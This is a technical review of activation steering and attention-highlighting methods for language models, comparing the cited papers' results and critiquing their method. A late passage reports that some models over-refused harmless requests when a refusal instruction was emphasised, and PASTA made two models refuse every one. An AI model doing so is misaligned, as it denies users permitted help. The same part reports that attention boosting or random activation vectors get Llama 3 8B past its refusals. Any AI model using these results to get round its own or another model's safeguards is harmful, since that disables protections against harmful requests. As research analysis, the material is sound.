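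A fair comparison would scale the strength of the edit, α, to the length of the activation at each token, because the same push has less effect on a long vector. A push of length 50 at right angles to a vector of length 100 turns it by 27 degrees, but the same push turns a vector of length 500 by only 6. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that activations at full stops and newlines can be unusually large.

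The experimenter should also try the edit at several layers. An edit at "Fuji" can affect the answer only through attention, and at layer 26 only about 15 layers remain for that. If the model has already moved the relevant information from "Fuji" to later positions, the edit comes too late, and its failure would not be evidence about content tokens.

### How often one language feature works

In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured success rates for steering with a single feature. They steered the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which continue a text instead of answering a user, towards Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French.

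For each language they took 1,000 English sentences with their translations and looked for features that were more active in one language than in the other. (*LangFIR* (2026) describes a way to find such features from monolingual text.) Using only the last token of each sentence gave better features at every layer than averaging over all its tokens. Since most sentences end in a full stop, the last token is usually a function token here too, so the result doesn't show whether its position or its being a function token made the difference.

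To steer, they raise feature j by Δⱼ, the average difference in its activation between the two languages. This amounts to

h ← h + Δⱼfⱼ

where fⱼ is the direction of the feature. It is the same operation as Zhang and colleagues', except that the data set the strength and nobody has to tune α.

Chou and colleagues tested this at every layer on 500 unfinished English sentences, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because", with continuations of up to 50 tokens. They used the language identifier FastText to classify each continuation by language. For comparison, they gave the instruction-tuned version of the 9B model the same sentences, preceded by "Please generate in Chinese" (or another language). The table shows the share of outputs in the target language.

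| Method (Gemma 2 9B) | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature added | 97.8% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 35.6% | 59.8% | 78.6% | 62.6% |

These rates are high, and they come from far more prompts than the 20 in the newline experiment. Chou and colleagues report the best of three candidate features, so the feature was again chosen using the test prompts, but with 500 prompts this can't inflate the rates by much. The prompting figures are less informative because they come from a different version of the model, and because a chat model given half an English sentence may just finish it in English.

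A continuation can be in the right language but make no sense, and fastText would presumably still count it as a success. In one of the steered Chinese outputs about inflation, ventilation ducts cause people to transfer their trust from one government to another, which finally leads to a coup. Another turns a sentence about replicating experiments into a multiple-choice exam, with a second question about wind farms.

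To check whether outputs kept the meaning of their English prompts, Chou and colleagues compared the two using LaBSE, a model that scores how similar texts are, even across languages. Outputs in the wrong language scored zero. The average was 0.51 for steered Chinese and 0.28 for prompted Chinese, but the zeros account for much of that gap. Dividing each average by its success rate gives a rough similarity for the outputs that were in Chinese of 0.52 with steering and 0.78 with prompting. By the same calculation, prompting also scores higher in the other three languages. Steering changed the language more reliably, but when prompting worked, its output stayed closer to the original sentence. Some of that closeness may come from outputs that merely translate the prompt.

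Chou and colleagues do not specify which tokens they steer. Their formula gives a layer but no token position, so they probably steer every token, including those the model generates. Their success rates are therefore hard to compare with those of an edit at one newline, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of steering the last token of the prompt.

Two of the five prompts for which they print outputs end in "by", a function token on Zhang and colleagues' list. The others end in "provide", "ensures" and "because", which aren't on the list. Each prompt has four steered continuations, one per language. Three of the eight continuations after "by" begin with at least one English word before the language changes, compared with two of the twelve after the other endings. Twenty selected examples can't establish a difference, but they do show that a prompt doesn't have to end in a function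 token for steering to work.

Steering improved sharply at layers 23 and 29 of the 9B model. In each of these layers, one attention head (head 1 in layer 23 and head 12 in layer 29) contributed much more to the language features than the others did. Chou and colleagues measured the contribution as the dot product of the head's output with the feature's direction. In layers 30 to 33, the largest contributions came from the output of layer 29, which suggests that the language was mostly determined by then. They acknowledge that these are correlations, and they did not switch the heads off to test whether the output language depends on them.

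### Features tied to the chat template

If the newline works well because it is part of the chat template, features tied to other parts of the template might be useful too. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Breaking the Block* with the markers that open a turn in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their paper is mainly about training SAEs for such models. They process one conversation at a time instead of following the usual practice of joining unrelated texts into long blocks. This makes reconstructions more accurate, especially at the markers.

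They ran 1,000 instructions through each model and, for each marker, selected the feature that was most active there on average. They also treat the words "user" and "assistant" as markers, since these have a fixed role in the template. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, all of these markers would be content tokens, because none is among the 122 most frequent tokens in web text. The rule therefore excludes from the function tokens those with the most purely structural role, though it was not designed for chat templates.

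Li and colleagues use the markers to choose a feature, but they may not add it there, since their steering formula does not mention a position either. They tried strengths of 15, 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200. In their judgement, strengths between about 15 and 50 made the answers more engaging and relevant, while those above 100 made them repetitive. Qwen's answers improved at strengths from 25 up to 75 or 100, depending on the question, while Llama's got worse beyond 25.

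This difference may be largely due to the features' different activation scales. At the marker that opens a turn, the chosen feature has an average activation of about 40 in Qwen and 4.4 in Llama. A strength of 100 is 2.5 times the usual activation in Qwen, while a strength of 25 is 5.7 times the usual activation in Llama. Llama's feature tolerates the larger increase relative to its usual activation. A range such as "15 to 50" therefore can't be reused for another model, or even for another feature of the same model.

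The evidence that steering improves answers is thin. Li and colleagues steered the models on ten questions but show the outputs for only three, and they describe the quality in words such as "polite" and "engaging", without scores. One question was about the main difference between a hammer and a magnet. Without steering, Qwen answers in a single paragraph that a hammer is a tool for hitting things while a magnet attracts certain metals. With steering at a strength of 100, it adds definitions and a numbered list, and states twice that the difference lies in their functions and properties. Li and colleagues consider this answer more convincing and better structured, but a reader could equally consider it padded.

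They conclude that features tied to the markers regulate coherence and organization, and may reflect "meta-cognitive" aspects of the model's reasoning. Longer, more orderly answers to a few questions can't support that conclusion. A stronger test would have judges compare steered and unsteered answers to a few hundred questions without knowing which is which. It should also include features that are equally active at ordinary words, because otherwise we can't tell whether the link to the template matters.

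## Does it matter which tokens are steered?

Testing whether position matters requires keeping the steering vector the same and changing only the tokens that receive it. Zhang and colleagues edited a single newline, so their demonstration can't show whether another token would have worked as well. Several other experiments vary the position, in the prompt or the generated text.

### Prompt tokens and output tokens

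Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, computed a mean-difference vector for each of 100 concepts from AxBench. They added the vectors at four sets of positions in the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. For each set, they looked for the smallest steering strength at which most outputs became corrupted, meaning nonsense, heavy repetition or broken symbols. A language model judged the outputs, and its labels matched human annotators' labels in 94% of cases.

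| Steered positions | Breaking point, Gemma | Breaking point, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

A single token can therefore take a push 10 to 16 times as strong as the push that breaks the text when applied to every prompt token. The size of the total push can't alone explain this difference. The outputs were up to 32 tokens long, so steering every output token at a strength of 50 adds as much as 1,600 units in total. Steering a 20-token prompt at a strength of 5 adds only 100, yet both are at the breaking point.

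One possible explanation is that the model needs an intact copy of the question. Later tokens can still attend to the unaltered question when only the last prompt token or the output is steered, but not when the whole prompt is steered. Gao and colleagues don't test this explanation. Their round numbers are rough estimates for choosing which strengths to try.

At these strengths, steering one token is closer to replacing its activation than to adjusting it. Suppose an activation has length 100 and a perpendicular steering vector has length 10. A strength of 3 turns the activation by 17 degrees, while a strength of 50 turns it by 79 degrees, so it points in nearly the same direction as the steering vector.

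A fair comparison between editing one newline and steering every token uses the best strength for each. A strength that works when every token is steered would probably be too weak for a single token, and one that works for a single token would ruin the text if applied to all of them. For steering only the function tokens of a prompt, perhaps eight out of 20, the breaking point would presumably be somewhere between 5 and 50, but it would have to be measured.

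The breaking points also don't show where steering works best, since a position may tolerate strong steering because steering has little effect there. The vectors themselves may work better at some positions than others, because Gao and colleagues measured them at the last token of each training text.

They mainly study why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. For each prompt, they computed an ideal direction, which is the difference between the model's activations with and without an instruction to express the concept. They found no meaningful relationship between how similar two prompts' ideal directions were and how similar the strengths needed to make the concept appear were (the correlation was −0.03). Outcomes on single prompts are hard to predict even when the position is fixed, so comparisons of positions should use the same large set of prompts for each.

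### Steering at random

The simplest way to steer fewer tokens is to choose them at random. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) steers each generated token independently with probability p, so p = 0.3 steers about 30% of the tokens. The paper also tests block steering, which makes one random choice per text, either to steer all of the first 32 or 64 tokens or to leave the whole text unsteered.

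They used both methods to make Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B less toxic, more fearful or sadder. On Llama, steering a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. For fear and sadness, it took 70% of the tokens to get over 75% of the full effect.

A block covers only part of a text, so block steering steers fewer tokens than random steering at the same p. The table therefore gives the share of tokens that Eshraghi and colleagues actually steered in Gemma. Both effects are changes in a classifier's probability.

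| Method | Tokens steered | Toxicity reduction | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, p = 0.1 | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Random, p = 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Random, p = 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random, p = 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| First 32 tokens, p = 0.5 | 13% | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| First 32 tokens, p = 0.9 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64 tokens, p = 0.5 | 26% | 0.108 | 0.092 |
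| First 64 tokens, p = 0.9 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

For toxicity, steering the first 64 tokens works no better than steering the first 32, so tokens 33 to 64 seem to contribute almost nothing. For fear, doubling the window nearly doubles the effect, so the later tokens count about as much as the early ones. The difference is similar when tokens are chosen at random. Steering 11% of them gives nearly half of the toxicity reduction that steering 87% gives, but only a twentieth of the increase in fear.

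A plausible reason is that the toxic prompts tend to elicit toxic replies, and a reply that starts politely tends to stay polite. A neutral prompt does not elicit fearful text, so the steering toward fear has to continue throughout the reply.

Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that neither method is consistently better when both steer the same share of tokens. But the coin flip puts block steering at a disadvantage, because it leaves some texts entirely unsteered. The toxicity reduction is roughly proportional to p, as expected if steered texts improve by a fixed amount and the others don't change. Always steering the first 32 tokens, which are about 30% of the tokens, should then reduce toxicity by about 0.230 ÷ 0.9 = 0.26. Random steering of the same share reduces it by 0.19. Steering early tokens is therefore probably more effective at reducing toxicity than steering tokens chosen at random.

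Any comparison of function tokens with content tokens has to control for their position in the text. If the steered function tokens happened to come earlier, steering them would appear to control toxicity better even if token type made no difference.

The experiment probably understates what sparse steering can do, because Eshraghi and colleagues chose the steering strength that worked best when they steered every token and used it for all the other settings. In a separate test, the best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, which agrees with the breaking points for single tokens.

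Perplexity and repetition increased with the share of steered tokens, but they depended even more on corrections that the researchers apply in all their main experiments. After steering an activation, the researchers rescale it to its original length and keep its component along the steering vector between 0 and 40. They also penalize repeated tokens during generation. In one test on Gemma, these corrections lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30.

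### Steering where the text is off target

Random steering makes many of its interventions at tokens where the text already has the desired trait. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues test two rules for choosing better tokens. Both use the dot product h · u to measure how well the current activation h aligns with the desired direction u. This direction is the steering vector v if the trait is wanted, and −v if the aim is to remove it.

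Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) steers a token if

h · u ≤ τ

so it picks the tokens that are furthest from the target. The researchers set the threshold τ on separate texts so that the rule uses up the steering budget, for example half of all tokens.

Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) also takes account of the preceding tokens. It first converts the alignment to a standard score ŝ by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then computes how far the text is from a goal of 0.75, keeps a running average of that error, and turns both into a probability of steering:

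e = 0.75 − ŝ

ē = 0.8 × previous ē + 0.2 × e

p = p₀ + 1.0 × e + 0.2 × ē

Values of p below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. Like CFP's threshold, the constant p₀ sets how much of the budget the rule uses. The other numbers are the researchers' default settings.

Suppose we want to reduce toxicity and the model is writing "They are idiots,". The table uses invented alignments, p₀ = −0.4, and a CFP threshold of 0 on the same scale.

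| Token | ŝ | e | ē | CFP steers? | CLABS probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| are | −0.25 | 1.0 | 0.20 | yes | 0.64 |
| idiots | −0.25 | 1.0 | 0.36 | yes | 0.67 |
| , | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.39 | no | 0.18 |

At "idiots", for instance, the running error is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.36, and the probability is −0.4 + 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.67. In a real run, steering at "are" would change the alignments that follow and perhaps the next word, but the table keeps both fixed.

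Without the running error, the last three probabilities would be 0.60, 0.60 and 0.10. So the running error makes steering slightly more likely after a stretch of off-target text, but the current token has a much larger effect. Neither rule depends on the kind of token, so a comma and a noun with the same alignment and history are treated the same way.

#### What the stability theorem covers

Because steering changes the alignment, and the alignment determines the next steering decision, CLABS could in principle overshoot and oscillate. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that it doesn't, provided that alignment responds to steering in a simple linear way:

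next ŝ = φŝ + (1 − φ)b + gm + noise

Here φ is the share of the current alignment that carries over to the next token, b is the level alignment returns to without steering, g is the boost from steering, and m is the same gate as before. With the default settings, their stability condition reduces to g ≤ φ. If 60% of the alignment carries over, the condition allows steering one token to raise the next token's alignment by at most 0.6 standard deviations. They don't report measured values of φ and g for either model, so we don't know whether the condition holds.

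The theorem also assumes that the probability p stays strictly between 0 and 1, which is unlikely to be true of most tokens. Since p changes by about 1 for each standard deviation of alignment, it lies between 0 and 1 only in a band about one standard deviation wide. If alignments are roughly normally distributed, that band contains at most 38% of tokens. For the other tokens, CLABS either always steers or never steers, much like CFP. Eshraghi and colleagues present the theorem only as a result about the linear model and rely on experiments for real text generation.

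#### What the experiments found

Eshraghi and colleagues compared the rules on the same two models and three traits. All the rules used the same vector, layer and nominal strength, and the share of tokens steered was within about four percentage points of the budget. CFP and CLABS changed the text more than the other rules in all six combinations of model and trait. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of random steering. With half of the tokens steered, CLABS had 89% to 92% of the full effect on the emotions.

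They also steered Gemma away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions, and measured the perplexity of its answers. The entropy rule applies steering at the positions where the model is most uncertain about the next token.

| Rule | 20% steered | 50% steered | 80% steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
| Entropy | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 |
| CFP | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| CLABS | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

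Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. Against these baselines, CFP and CLABS cause little damage even when they steer half of the tokens, whereas randomly steering 80% is almost as harmful as steering all of them. At every budget, the two judge models preferred the answers steered by CFP and CLABS to the unsteered ones in 51% to 57% of cases.

Steering toward fear gave worse results, presumably because a frightened answer is less useful. At a budget of 50%, the judges preferred CFP's answers to the unsteered ones in only 47% of cases. Random steering did worse, with one judge preferring its answers in 41% of cases and the other in 45%.

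In a test on toxicity with shorter texts, most of CLABS's improvement over random steering came from the current token, and little came from memory. Eshraghi and colleagues removed parts of CLABS and reset the budget to 50% each time. Random steering, which uses a constant probability, reduced toxicity by 0.12. Using only the current error reduced it by 0.21, using only the running error by 0.15, and using both by 0.24. Memory therefore added 0.03, only slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.02 across three runs.

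Toxicity reductions can only be compared reliably within one experiment, because the two papers used different prompts and the texts in *A Coin Flip Per Token* were twice as long. Steering half the tokens at random reduced Gemma's toxicity by 0.24 there, the same reduction the full CLABS achieves here.

Even within the experiment, the rules differ in more than the choice of tokens. The corrections keep the activation's component along v between 0 and 40, which means that the same nominal push can have very different effects. Suppose the nominal push is −35, as it is for toxicity in Gemma. A token whose component along the toxic direction is 30 would go to −5, and the correction brings it back to 0, a real change of 30. A token that starts at 5 also ends at 0, a change of only 5. One that starts at −10 ends at 0 as well, which makes it slightly more toxic. (This ignores the rescaling.)

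CFP would steer the token at 30 but not the other two. Part of its advantage could therefore come from larger actual changes rather than better timing. We can't tell how large that part is without knowing how often the limits apply. However, CFP makes these changes with less damage to fluency than random steering.

The classifiers may also score some steered texts too highly. For the prompt "Let's be friends!!", both CFP and CLABS produce a continuation that begins "I'm not a big fan of the word 'fear,'". The CFP text then discusses leaving one's comfort zone, and the CLABS text discusses public speaking. Both texts are coherent and mention fear, but they hardly express it.

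### Steering between reasoning steps

*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the method closest to newline steering. It works on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and steers only at the blank lines between reasoning steps. In the models used in the paper, a blank line is typically a single token made of two newlines.

They sort the steps into three kinds by keyword. A step that begins with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "let me check" is a reflection, and one that begins with "Alternatively" or proposes "another approach" is a transition. All other steps are execution, the actual work on the problem. On problems of similar difficulty, wrong answers contained more steps than right ones, and most of the extra steps were reflections and transitions.

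The steering vector is computed from the model's activations on 1,000 math training problems, saved at the blank line of each step. It is the average activation for execution steps minus the average for reflection and transition steps.

While the model solves a new problem, they add this vector at every blank line, at one layer and with a strength of 1. This makes the model more likely to continue working and less likely to start checking or changing course.

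The token just before a new step is a sensible place to intervene, because the model predicts the step's first word there, and that word often settles what kind of step it will be. This also steers very few tokens. If steps were 40 tokens long (an invented figure), the share would be 2.5%, far below the 20% to 80% in the perplexity comparison.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 500 competition problems with two small reasoning models from DeepSeek. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

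| Model and decoding | Accuracy, before → after | Length in tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, greedy | 67.0% → 78.0% | 4,526 → 3,154 |
| 1.5B, sampling | 79.9% → 81.6% | 4,021 → 2,976 |
| 7B, greedy | 85.8% → 89.4% | 3,389 → 2,661 |
| 7B, sampling | 89.7% → 91.3% | 3,334 → 2,695 |

The reduction in reasoning length is more dependable than the gain in accuracy. Steering shortened the reasoning by 19% to 30% in all four cases without any loss of accuracy. It also raised the smallest model's accuracy by 11 points, but switching from greedy decoding to sampling, without any steering, raised it more, to 79.9%. Chen and colleagues note that steering keeps the model from getting stuck in endless rechecking. Greedy decoding is prone to such loops, so much of the accuracy gain may come from escaping them.

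The preview version of QwQ 32B, a larger model, gained only 0.6 points with greedy decoding and lost 1.1 points on the harder problems, although its reasoning was about 19% shorter. The vector also transferred from mathematics to programming. With sampling, it raised the 7B model's success rate on coding problems from 49.7% to 56.3%.

A simpler method gets much of the same benefit. Chen and colleagues also tried lowering the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" whenever the model picks its next token, without changing its activations. This word penalty raised the smallest model's greedy accuracy to 76.6% and cut the length to 3,340 tokens. But the model then expressed more of its reflections in other words, whereas steering reduced those rephrased reflections too. Steering was also clearly better for the 7B model on code, scoring 51.7% with greedy decoding against the penalty's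 46.3%.

The direction of steering matters. When Chen and colleagues weakened execution at the blank lines instead, the 7B model's greedy accuracy on the competition problems fell from 85.8% to 65.0%. They also varied the layer, the strength and the kind of step they suppressed, but not the position, so we don't know whether steering at the blank line works better than steering at, say, the fifth word of each step.

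*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) applies the method to pruned reasoning models, which have had some of their weights removed. It builds the vector from a different set of mathematics problems but again steers only at step boundaries.

Testing other positions would be easy. One could apply the same vector to the same number of tokens per step, but in the middle of steps, at a comma or a noun. One would also have to compute a new vector at each position, because a vector measured at blank lines may work best at blank lines.

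### Function tokens against content tokens

None of these experiments compares function tokens with content tokens at the same budget and strength. That comparison would directly test the proposal to steer at function tokens and would need only small changes to what Eshraghi and colleagues did.

Function tokens make up about 40% of web text by Zhang and colleagues' definition. To steer 20% of tokens in each of three runs, one could steer a random half of the function tokens in the first run, a random third of the content tokens in the second, and a random fifth of all tokens in the third. The model has already generated the current token when the edit takes place, so a program could look it up in a list of function tokens.

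Choosing at random within each class would also spread the steered tokens over the whole text, which matters because early tokens affect toxicity. Eshraghi and colleagues' steering vector would suit the test too, because they compute it from feature activations averaged over all the tokens of a text, not just one kind. Steering strength would take more care, because the researchers would have to report how far each activation actually moved, or remove the limits that make the actual change differ from the nominal one.

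The entropy rule provides indirect evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs, the hardest tokens to predict were content tokens right after function tokens. In "she moved to Paris", the model is most uncertain at "to", when it predicts "Paris". But the entropy of that prediction is known only after the model has computed it, so the rule steers one token later, at "Paris". The rule therefore probably steers content tokens more often than chance would, and at small budgets it was among the least effective rules. This suggests that content tokens after uncertain predictions are not especially good places to steer, but it doesn't show that function tokens are better.

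Even if steering function tokens worked better than steering content tokens, it would be the best choice in practice only if it also beat CFP, or improved CFP when the two were combined, for example by steering only the function tokens with the lowest alignment. CFP already does much better than random selection, and it needs only one dot product per token, about a millionth of the compute used to run the model.

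## Can a model be controlled by making it attend more to chosen words?

Prompt highlighting methods increase the attention a model gives to words the user marks in the prompt, usually the instruction. Adding a steering vector changes what a token's activation contains, whereas highlighting changes only how much later tokens draw on it. Highlighting addresses a common failure in which a model overlooks an instruction because the prompt is long or other text conflicts with it.

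### What a bias before the softmax does

The simplest method adds a constant δ to the attention scores of the marked words before the softmax. Suppose these words together hold a share a of a head's attention, so that all other positions hold 1 − a. Since exp(score + δ) is e^δ times exp(score), the bias multiplies the marked part by e^δ and leaves the rest as it was. The softmax then divides both parts by their new total:

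new share = ae^δ ÷ (1 − a + ae^δ)

If a = 0.10 and δ = 2, then e^δ is about 7.39. The marked part becomes 0.739, the total becomes 0.9 + 0.739 = 1.639, and the marked part's new share is 0.739 / 1.639, or about 0.45.

That gain comes from the other positions, whose combined share falls from 0.90 to 0.55. Each loses 39% of its attention, however relevant it is, because the softmax divides all their weights by 1.639. The bias doesn't change the ratios within either group, so a marked word that had four times the attention of another still does.

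The effect depends heavily on how much attention a head already gives the marked words. If that share is only 0.1%, a bias of 2 raises it to 0.7%, so a modest bias hardly affects heads that attend little to those words.

### PASTA and the choice of heads

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which most later work uses as its baseline. After the softmax, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked words by 0.01 and rescales the weights to sum to one. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) rewrites this as a constant bias added to the marked words' attention scores before the softmax. For a factor of 0.01, the bias is ln 100, or about 4.6, which would raise the marked words' share of attention from, for example, 0.10 to 0.92.

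When Zhang, Singh and colleagues applied this to every head of LLaMA 7B, the model followed a formatting instruction less well than without steering. They therefore use profiling to choose which heads to steer. They steer one head at a time on 1,000 training examples from each of several tasks, rank the heads by the model's performance, and keep those in the top k for every task. With four tasks and k = 400, this leaves 53 of the model's 1,024 heads. If the four rankings were unrelated, about 24 heads would pass by chance, so the rankings do overlap more than chance predicts, but many of the 53 may still have passed by chance. Profiling on this scale takes about four million runs of the model, but it only has to be done once per model.

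The researchers tested PASTA on four tasks. In two, the user marks an instruction, which is to return a person's occupation in the data format JSON in one task and to replace "she" and "he" with "they" in the other. In the third, the user marks the first sentence of a biography, which mentions the person's occupation, and the model has to name that occupation. In the fourth, CounterFact, the prompt gives an old fact and a new one, the user marks the new one, and the model should assign it a higher probability than the old one. The table shows LLaMA 7B's scores in percent.

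| Task | No steering | Three examples in the prompt | PASTA, heads chosen on other tasks | PASTA, heads chosen on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 60.0 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Pronouns changed | 71.8 | 59.1 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| Occupation | 87.4 | 88.8 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| New fact preferred | 58.5 | 87.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

Zhang, Singh and colleagues report that PASTA beats putting examples in the prompt by an average of 22 points when the heads are chosen on all four tasks, which requires labelled examples of the task being tested. When the heads are chosen on the other tasks only, the average gain is about 12 points, which is the better guide to how PASTA would do on a new instruction.

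The occupation and CounterFact tasks also favour any method of this kind, because the marked text contains the answer. Deleting the old fact from the prompt might work just as well. These scores show that the model follows the marks, but a user who knew what to mark would often know the answer already.

Too much emphasis can make a model's answers less accurate. With heads chosen on all four tasks, PASTA raised the older model GPT-J's share of valid JSON from 29% to 92%, while the share of answers with the correct occupation fell from 25% to 19%. The model followed the marked format but made less use of the biography. Zhang, Singh and colleagues found the same trade-off as they steered more heads, and they recommend steering 50 to 150.

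### Steering every head

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, avoid profiling by adjusting the bias to each head. Their method, SpotLight, works in all layers and heads. At each position it measures the share of attention on the marked words, and if this is below a target, usually 0.1, it adds

δ = ln(target ÷ current share)

to their scores. A share of 0.02 gets a bias of ln 5, about 1.6, and rises to 0.093. It falls slightly short of 0.1 because the bias also increases the total that the softmax divides by.

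*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) proposes an even simpler method, InstABoost. It adds the same constant in every head and layer, as Dangal and Shakya do for function tokens. The next table applies the formulas to four heads that start with different shares of attention on the marked words.

| Share before | PASTA (if the head is selected) | SpotLight, target 0.1 | Constant bias of 2 |
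|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 67% | 9% | 13% |
| 10% | 92% | 10% | 45% |
| 40% | 99% | 40% | 83% |

PASTA turns a head almost completely towards the marked words if the head already gave them even a tenth of its attention. SpotLight leaves such heads alone and pushes hardest on those that barely attended to the words, while a constant bias mostly strengthens heads that already attended to them. A model can still work when every head spends 9% of its attention on the instruction, but not when every head spends 92%. This probably explains why Zhang, Singh and colleagues found that steering all heads with PASTA was harmful, whereas Venkateswaran and Contractor found that steering all heads with SpotLight worked better than steering single heads or layers.

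Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. SpotLight raised the share of these prompts for which a model followed every instruction by 5 to 11 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B went from 42% to 51% and Qwen2.5 72B from 49% to 55%, while PASTA reached 44% and 52% on the same two models. IFEval prompts mix instructions with the task, so the researchers first had another model separate them to get a block of text they could mark.

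The benefit was larger in long conversations. Over five turns, accuracy fell by 18.2% on average without steering and by 9.3% with SpotLight. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from two of ten paragraphs, marking the supporting facts raised the share of exact answers by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The model still has to combine the facts after attending to them.

Too much emphasis also caused problems here. In a test with harmful and harmless requests, the marked text was an instruction to refuse the harmful ones. A higher SpotLight target produced more correct refusals, but also more refusals of harmless requests. PASTA made two of the models refuse every harmless request. For IFEval, Venkateswaran and Contractor report that the target hardly matters. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports a significant drop in performance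 at a target of 0.3 and uses 0.1 instead. It relies on its own implementation of SpotLight because no official code was available.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama 3 8B across 15 tasks. They tuned InstABoost and SpotLight on separate examples but kept PASTA's settings fixed, which may put PASTA at a disadvantage. The table gives average success rates in percent for five groups of tasks.

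| Tasks | No instruction | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 16.0 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Emotion | 4.3 | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Question answering | 59.0 | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Avoiding toxicity | 5.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |

Most of the improvement on persona and emotion comes from writing the instruction, and extra attention to it adds as much as 23 points. For question answering and toxicity, no attention method beats the plain instruction. Guardieiro and colleagues say InstABoost never does worse than the instruction alone, though it scores slightly lower on toxicity, by a difference well within the margin of error.

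InstABoost succeeded in 59.4% of jailbreaking cases, where the aim is to get the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. This is weak evidence that attention to the instruction was responsible, because adding a random vector to the model's activations succeeded in 82.5% of cases. Almost any disturbance may be enough to stop this model from refusing.

The methods also behave differently at high strength. Guardieiro and colleagues told the model to sound sad and asked it to define art. A strong mean-difference vector for sadness produced repetitive nonsense. With a SpotLight target of 0.4, the model wrote grammatical sentences about its deep sadness but never mentioned art. InstABoost still produced a relevant answer when it multiplied the instruction's exponentials by 19, equivalent to a bias of about 2.9.

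They explain the trade-off with a simplified model in which m rules from the instruction compete with k rules from the rest of the prompt. A bias B multiplies the strength that the competing rules need to override the instruction by up to

(me^B + k) ÷ (m + k)

With one instruction rule, nine others and B = 2, this is 1.64, the same factor by which the softmax divided the weights of the unmarked words in the first example. Text that might override the instruction and text that the model needs for its answer are weakened equally, because the attention scores alone don't show which is which.

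### Emphasis without storing the attention weights

A prompt of 4,362 tokens has up to 19 million attention weights per head. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention compute them in small blocks and never store them all. PASTA and SpotLight, as published, need the stored weights, so they can't use these implementations. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on prompts of that length, PASTA raised the time per example for Qwen3 8B from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds and peak memory from 28 to 51 GB.

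Their own method, SEKA, edits the keys of the marked words before the model computes any attention:

k ← k + gPk

Here P is a projection that keeps only the part of the key along certain directions, and g sets the strength. To find these directions, SEKA records each head's keys for the same words in three settings: with no question, with a question that the words answer, and with an unrelated question. A matrix decomposition then picks out the directions that dominate when the words are relevant. The full method adds a similar term for the unrelated question. SEKA edits only heads whose keys differ enough between the relevant and the unrelated question. It added 0.03 seconds per example and used almost no extra memory.

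Unlike a constant bias, this edit's effect depends on the query. Suppose a key is (2, 3), P keeps only the first entry, and g = 0.5. The key becomes (3, 3). For the query (1, 0), the product q · k rises from 2 to 3, and for (0, 1) it stays at 3. For (−1, 0), it falls from −2 to −3, so the edit lowers the attention to a word that the user marked. This may be why the best strength was negative for one model and task, Gemma 3 12B changing pronouns, in *PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

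PRISM-Δ, by Ge and colleagues, finds the directions differently. The directions that dominate for a relevant question may also dominate for an unrelated one, so PRISM-Δ subtracts one case from the other before the decomposition, which cancels whatever they share. It also weights every head instead of including or excluding it. The table compares the methods on Qwen3 8B, in percent.

| Method | New fact preferred | Occupation | Pronouns changed |
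|---|---|---|---|
| No emphasis | 39.0 | 76.1 | 98.0 |
| Asterisks around the marked words | 56.2 | 80.6 | 98.1 |
| PASTA | 92.7 | 86.3 | 98.9 |
| SEKA with random directions | 96.1 | 87.3 | 98.1 |
| SEKA | 99.1 | 88.7 | 98.6 |
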